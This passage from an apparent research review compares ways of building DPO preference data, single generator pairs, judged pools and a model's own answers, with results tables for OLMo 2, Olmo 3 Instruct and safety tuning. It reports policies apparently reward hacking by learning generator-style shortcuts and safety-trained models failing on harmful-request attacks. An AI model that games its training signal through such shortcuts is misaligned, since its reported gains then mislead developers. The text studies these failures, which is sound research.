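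The result is striking, but maths answers follow unusually rigid formats, and the test covered only two pairs of generators. Without the same test on the judged data, it is hard to know how much of this effect the pool had removed.

They also point to the training logs. Policies trained on single pairs ranked their training pairs correctly about 27 per cent more often than policies trained on the judged data, and had wider reward margins, yet they scored lower on the benchmarks. The researchers read this as reward hacking because, they argue, both datasets had the same prompts and the same difference in quality between answers. The prompts were the same, but the researchers had replaced all the answers, so the difference in quality probably changed. Qwen3 32B is much better than Qwen3 0.6B, while a judge often has to choose between two similar answers. Easier pairs could produce the same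 logs without reward hacking.

### More models without a judge

Nobody can list every shortcut in a varied dataset in advance, so removing them all is impractical. The researchers instead tested their explanation by adding generators, still without a judge. If shortcuts cause the damage, the added variety should reduce it.

They sorted nine models into three tiers by their scores on IFEval, GSM8K and MBPP, a test of writing short Python programs. The top tier included Gemma 2 27B, and the bottom one included Qwen2 0.5B. For each prompt, they drew two tiers at random and one model from each, then marked the answer from the higher tier as chosen. In a simpler version, they mixed seven of the models already used in the single pairs. The table gives the change in average score on the seven tests.

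| Model trained | Five single pairs, average | Best single pair | Seven models mixed | Nine models in tiers | Judged pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +1.32 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +1.64 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.98 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.80 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Three of the four models gained more from nine generators than from the average single pair. On average, using nine generators closed a little over a quarter of the gap to the judged data. For two of the models, a lucky choice of single pair did better than the nine generators.

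Most of the improvement came from IFEval, where Qwen1.5 4B gained 9.1 points with nine generators and nothing with single pairs of generators. On the other six tests, the nine-model data beat the average single pair for two models and did worse for the other two. IFEval was one of the three tests used to set the tiers, so the chosen answers tended to come from models that follow instructions well. Those answers could have taught that skill even if the variety of generators made no difference.

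The seven-model version is a cleaner test of variety because it reuses generators from the single pairs. It scored 0.2 to 0.4 points higher than the average single pair for three models and about the same for the fourth, so variety alone seems to help a little. Most of the judged pool's lead must come from something else, most likely the judge, which can pick the better answer to each prompt instead of relying on a model's general reputation.

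### Why single pairs worked elsewhere

These results are hard to reconcile with *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, in which pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B improved OLMo 2 7B as much as its original judged data did. The choice of benchmarks doesn't explain the conflict, because on the same four tests, or close versions of them, OLMo 2 7B gained 6.1 points on average from a single pair of generators, while OLMo 2 1B got slightly worse. But the two studies differed in many other ways.

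| | 2025 study, large gains | 2026 study, little or no gain |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained | Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, both straight after SFT | OLMo 2 1B straight after SFT, and six finished chat models |
| Generators | Small Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 models | Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 models of up to 32 billion parameters |
| Sampling | Always the most likely next token | Slightly random (temperature 0.2) |
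| Answers that hit the length limit | Kept, including some that repeat themselves | Discarded |
| Prompts | From Tülu 3's and OLMo 2 7B's preference data | From OLMo 2 1B's preference data |
| Length of training | About 3,000 to 8,000 steps of 32 pairs for Tülu 3 | 1,000 steps of 128 pairs |

How overlong answers are handled may matter more than it seems. In the 2025 study, the smallest models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, and these answers became rejected examples. This may explain why the rejected answers in that study were longer than the chosen ones, whereas the usual bias favours longer answers.

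The choice of generators can't fully explain the conflicting results, because Qwen3 32B and 0.6B produced both a large gain and a small one. Ettinger and colleagues used these two models, again with their written-out reasoning switched off, to make pairs for a development version of Olmo 3 Instruct 7B. Its average on nine tests rose from 51.9 to 57.6, and the gain was still 3.6 points without AlpacaEval 2. OLMo 2 1B gained only 0.67 points from the same two generators. Both sets of pairs favoured long answers, so a strong shortcut such as length doesn't prevent a large gain.

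The two projects agree that judged data gives better IFEval scores. The Qwen3 pairs lowered the Olmo 3 model's score from 83.2 to 78.6, while the best judged pairs lowered it only to 82.3. OLMo 2 1B gained 7.8 points from judged data and lost 0.3 on average from data made by a single pair of models. A large model's answer is usually better than a small one's, but it may miss a word limit that the small one meets. A judge that reads both answers can notice this.

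The amount of training is another possible cause. In the 2026 study, training on the generated pairs at a learning rate of 0.000001 often did serious damage, and the best results frequently came from a rate ten times lower. At that lower rate, 1,000 steps may barely change the policy, which would explain why so many scores hardly moved. The 2025 study used similar rates for several times as many steps. More steps might have helped the 2026 runs, or they might have done the same damage as a higher rate.

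The starting model probably also matters. The six finished chat models had less to gain from any preference data, and the judged pool added only 0.5 to 1.8 points to the three largest. In *Research in the Wild*, a talk about bringing delta learning from research into Olmo 3, Geng and Lambert (2026) describe one SFT model that scored lower than another before DPO but far higher afterwards. A benchmark average before DPO is evidently a poor guide to what a model can learn from preference pairs. Lee and colleagues also improved their reasoning model with answers from only two generators, so the successes extend beyond one family of trained models.

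None of these studies changes one factor at a time, so the conflict remains unexplained. Training OLMo 2 7B on the 2026 study's pairs, and OLMo 2 1B on the pairs from Qwen 2.5, would show whether the data or the trained model causes the difference.

### When one model writes both answers

In safety training, using more models to write the answers can make the trained model less safe. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, built preference data from 10,000 safety prompts in seven ways and trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on each version. They then gave each trained model 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o rate the answers for harm from 1 to 5. An attack counted as successful if the answer received a 5. The table shows the results averaged over the six models.

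| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the model's own answers | Worst of the model's own answers | 14.3 |
| Best from a pool of 11 models | Worst from the same pool | 22.2 |
| Preferred by human raters in the original dataset | Rejected by human raters | 25.7 |
| Best from a pool of 6 similar-sized models | Worst from the same pool | 28.3 |
| GPT-4o's answer | The model's own answer | 53.8 |
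| A larger model's answer | The model's own answer | 54.8 |
| Preferred by human raters in the original dataset | The model's own answer | 56.5 |

A reward model picked the best and worst answers in the first, second and fourth rows. Each of the six models had its lowest rate of successful attacks when trained on its own answers. On a cruder measure, which only checks for stock refusal phrases, the pool of 11 models came first or tied for first for all six, so the order of the top two is less certain than their lead over the bottom three.

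Wang and colleagues trace the failures to how easily the policy can tell the two answers apart. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers and the model wrote the rejected ones, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a linear classifier could separate the two sets with almost no overlap. The policy can lower the loss by writing more like GPT-4o, without learning to refuse anything. When the model wrote both answers, the loss fell slowly. Both answers then have the same style, so the policy has to learn from whatever the reward model preferred.

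Pairs can also be too hard to tell apart. Across all the models and datasets, attacks succeeded least often when the classifier could distinguish chosen from rejected answers moderately well. Wang and colleagues suggest that pairs with almost no visible difference provide too weak a signal about safety.

Despite the title, these results fit the formula for shortcut features. The three worst datasets each have one source for every chosen answer and another for every rejected one, as in the single pairs in the 2026 study. The pools did much better because their models could appear in either role. A single model writing both answers did best. The gap in the formula starts at zero for such data and grows only if the reward model favours one of the model's habits. The number of generators matters less than whether an answer's source predicts its label.

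Wang and colleagues couldn't identify the shortcut. When they trained one model on pairs with human-preferred answers as chosen and the model's own as rejected, 51 per cent of attacks succeeded. The rate was 49 per cent when they matched the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers, 60 per cent when they removed stray formatting, and 53 per cent when they kept only pairs whose answers were equally relevant. Each test used 100 requests, so chance could account for all of these changes.

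Wrong labels are another possible cause. A rule that always rejects the model's own answer will do so even when that answer is a sound refusal, which teaches the model to refuse less. A reward model that compares the answers avoids many of these mistakes, so wrong labels would produce much the same ranking in the table as shortcuts. Dropping the pairs with GPT-4o's answers in which the reward model scores the model's own answer higher would help to separate the two causes.

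Wang and colleagues report that the choice of data hardly affected the models' general abilities. Each model's average score on five general tests varied by no more than two points depending on the data. But most of those tests are multiple-choice questions about knowledge and common sense, which preference tuning rarely changes much, so they couldn't have revealed a difference in the quality of written answers.

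### Olmo 3 Instruct's mixture

Ettinger and colleagues used both a judged pool and a single pair of generators for Olmo 3 Instruct, after testing each on the development model.

| Preference data | Average of nine tests | BigBenchHard | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 51.9 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 83.2 | 23.8 |
| OLMo 2's judged data | 55.5 | 55.6 | 71.3 | 84.5 | 35.2 |
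| New judge and newer generators | 55.4 | 51.2 | 72.2 | 80.8 | 47.5 |
| The same, with weak models in every pool | 56.3 | 50.4 | 71.6 | 81.9 | 44.4 |
| The same, with the worst answer rejected | 57.4 | 53.6 | 72.6 | 82.3 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B only | 57.6 | 49.5 | 79.1 | 78.6 | 46.1 |
| Both kinds | 60.4 | 66.9 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 49.8 |

The newer judge and generators brought no overall gain until the team widened the quality gap between the two answers in each pair. The team included some answers from weaker models in every set, and rejected the worst answer instead of a random lower-rated one. Together these changes added 2.0 points, which brought the judged data level with the Qwen3 pairs.

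The Qwen3 pairs improved MATH scores much more, while the judged pairs better preserved the model's ability to follow precise instructions. A model trained on both kinds kept nearly all of both advantages and scored 2.8 points higher on average than one trained on the Qwen3 pairs alone.

Much of that extra gain comes from BigBenchHard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The model trained on the combined data scored 13 points higher on it than the models trained on either part alone. Without that test, the lead over the Qwen3 pairs falls from 2.8 to 1.0 points, and the lead over the judged pairs falls from 3.0 to 1.6. Ai2 lists a similar rise for the released 7-billion-parameter model, from 51.0 after SFT to 69.3 after DPO, so the jump wasn't a fluke of one development run. It is unclear why the mixture helps so much on this test. Adding judged pairs brings in more generators, which should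 make the two Qwen3 models' habits less useful as shortcuts, but it also adds the judge's assessments of individual answers, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

In the dataset's multi-turn conversations, the chosen and rejected versions differ only in the last turn, so the label can't reflect a mix of better and worse turns. To choose the final model, the team took the checkpoint with the best benchmark scores for each limit on the difference in length between chosen and rejected answers. It then compared those checkpoints by reading their answers and weighing the scores against the length of the answers.

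Geng and Lambert note that SmolLM3, an open model from Hugging Face, used similar preference data. They also list side effects that the original research on delta learning hadn't examined. Some models' responses identified them as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. Other models did better on hallucination tests but seemed to hallucinate more in ordinary use, which Geng and Lambert attribute to the bias towards longer answers.
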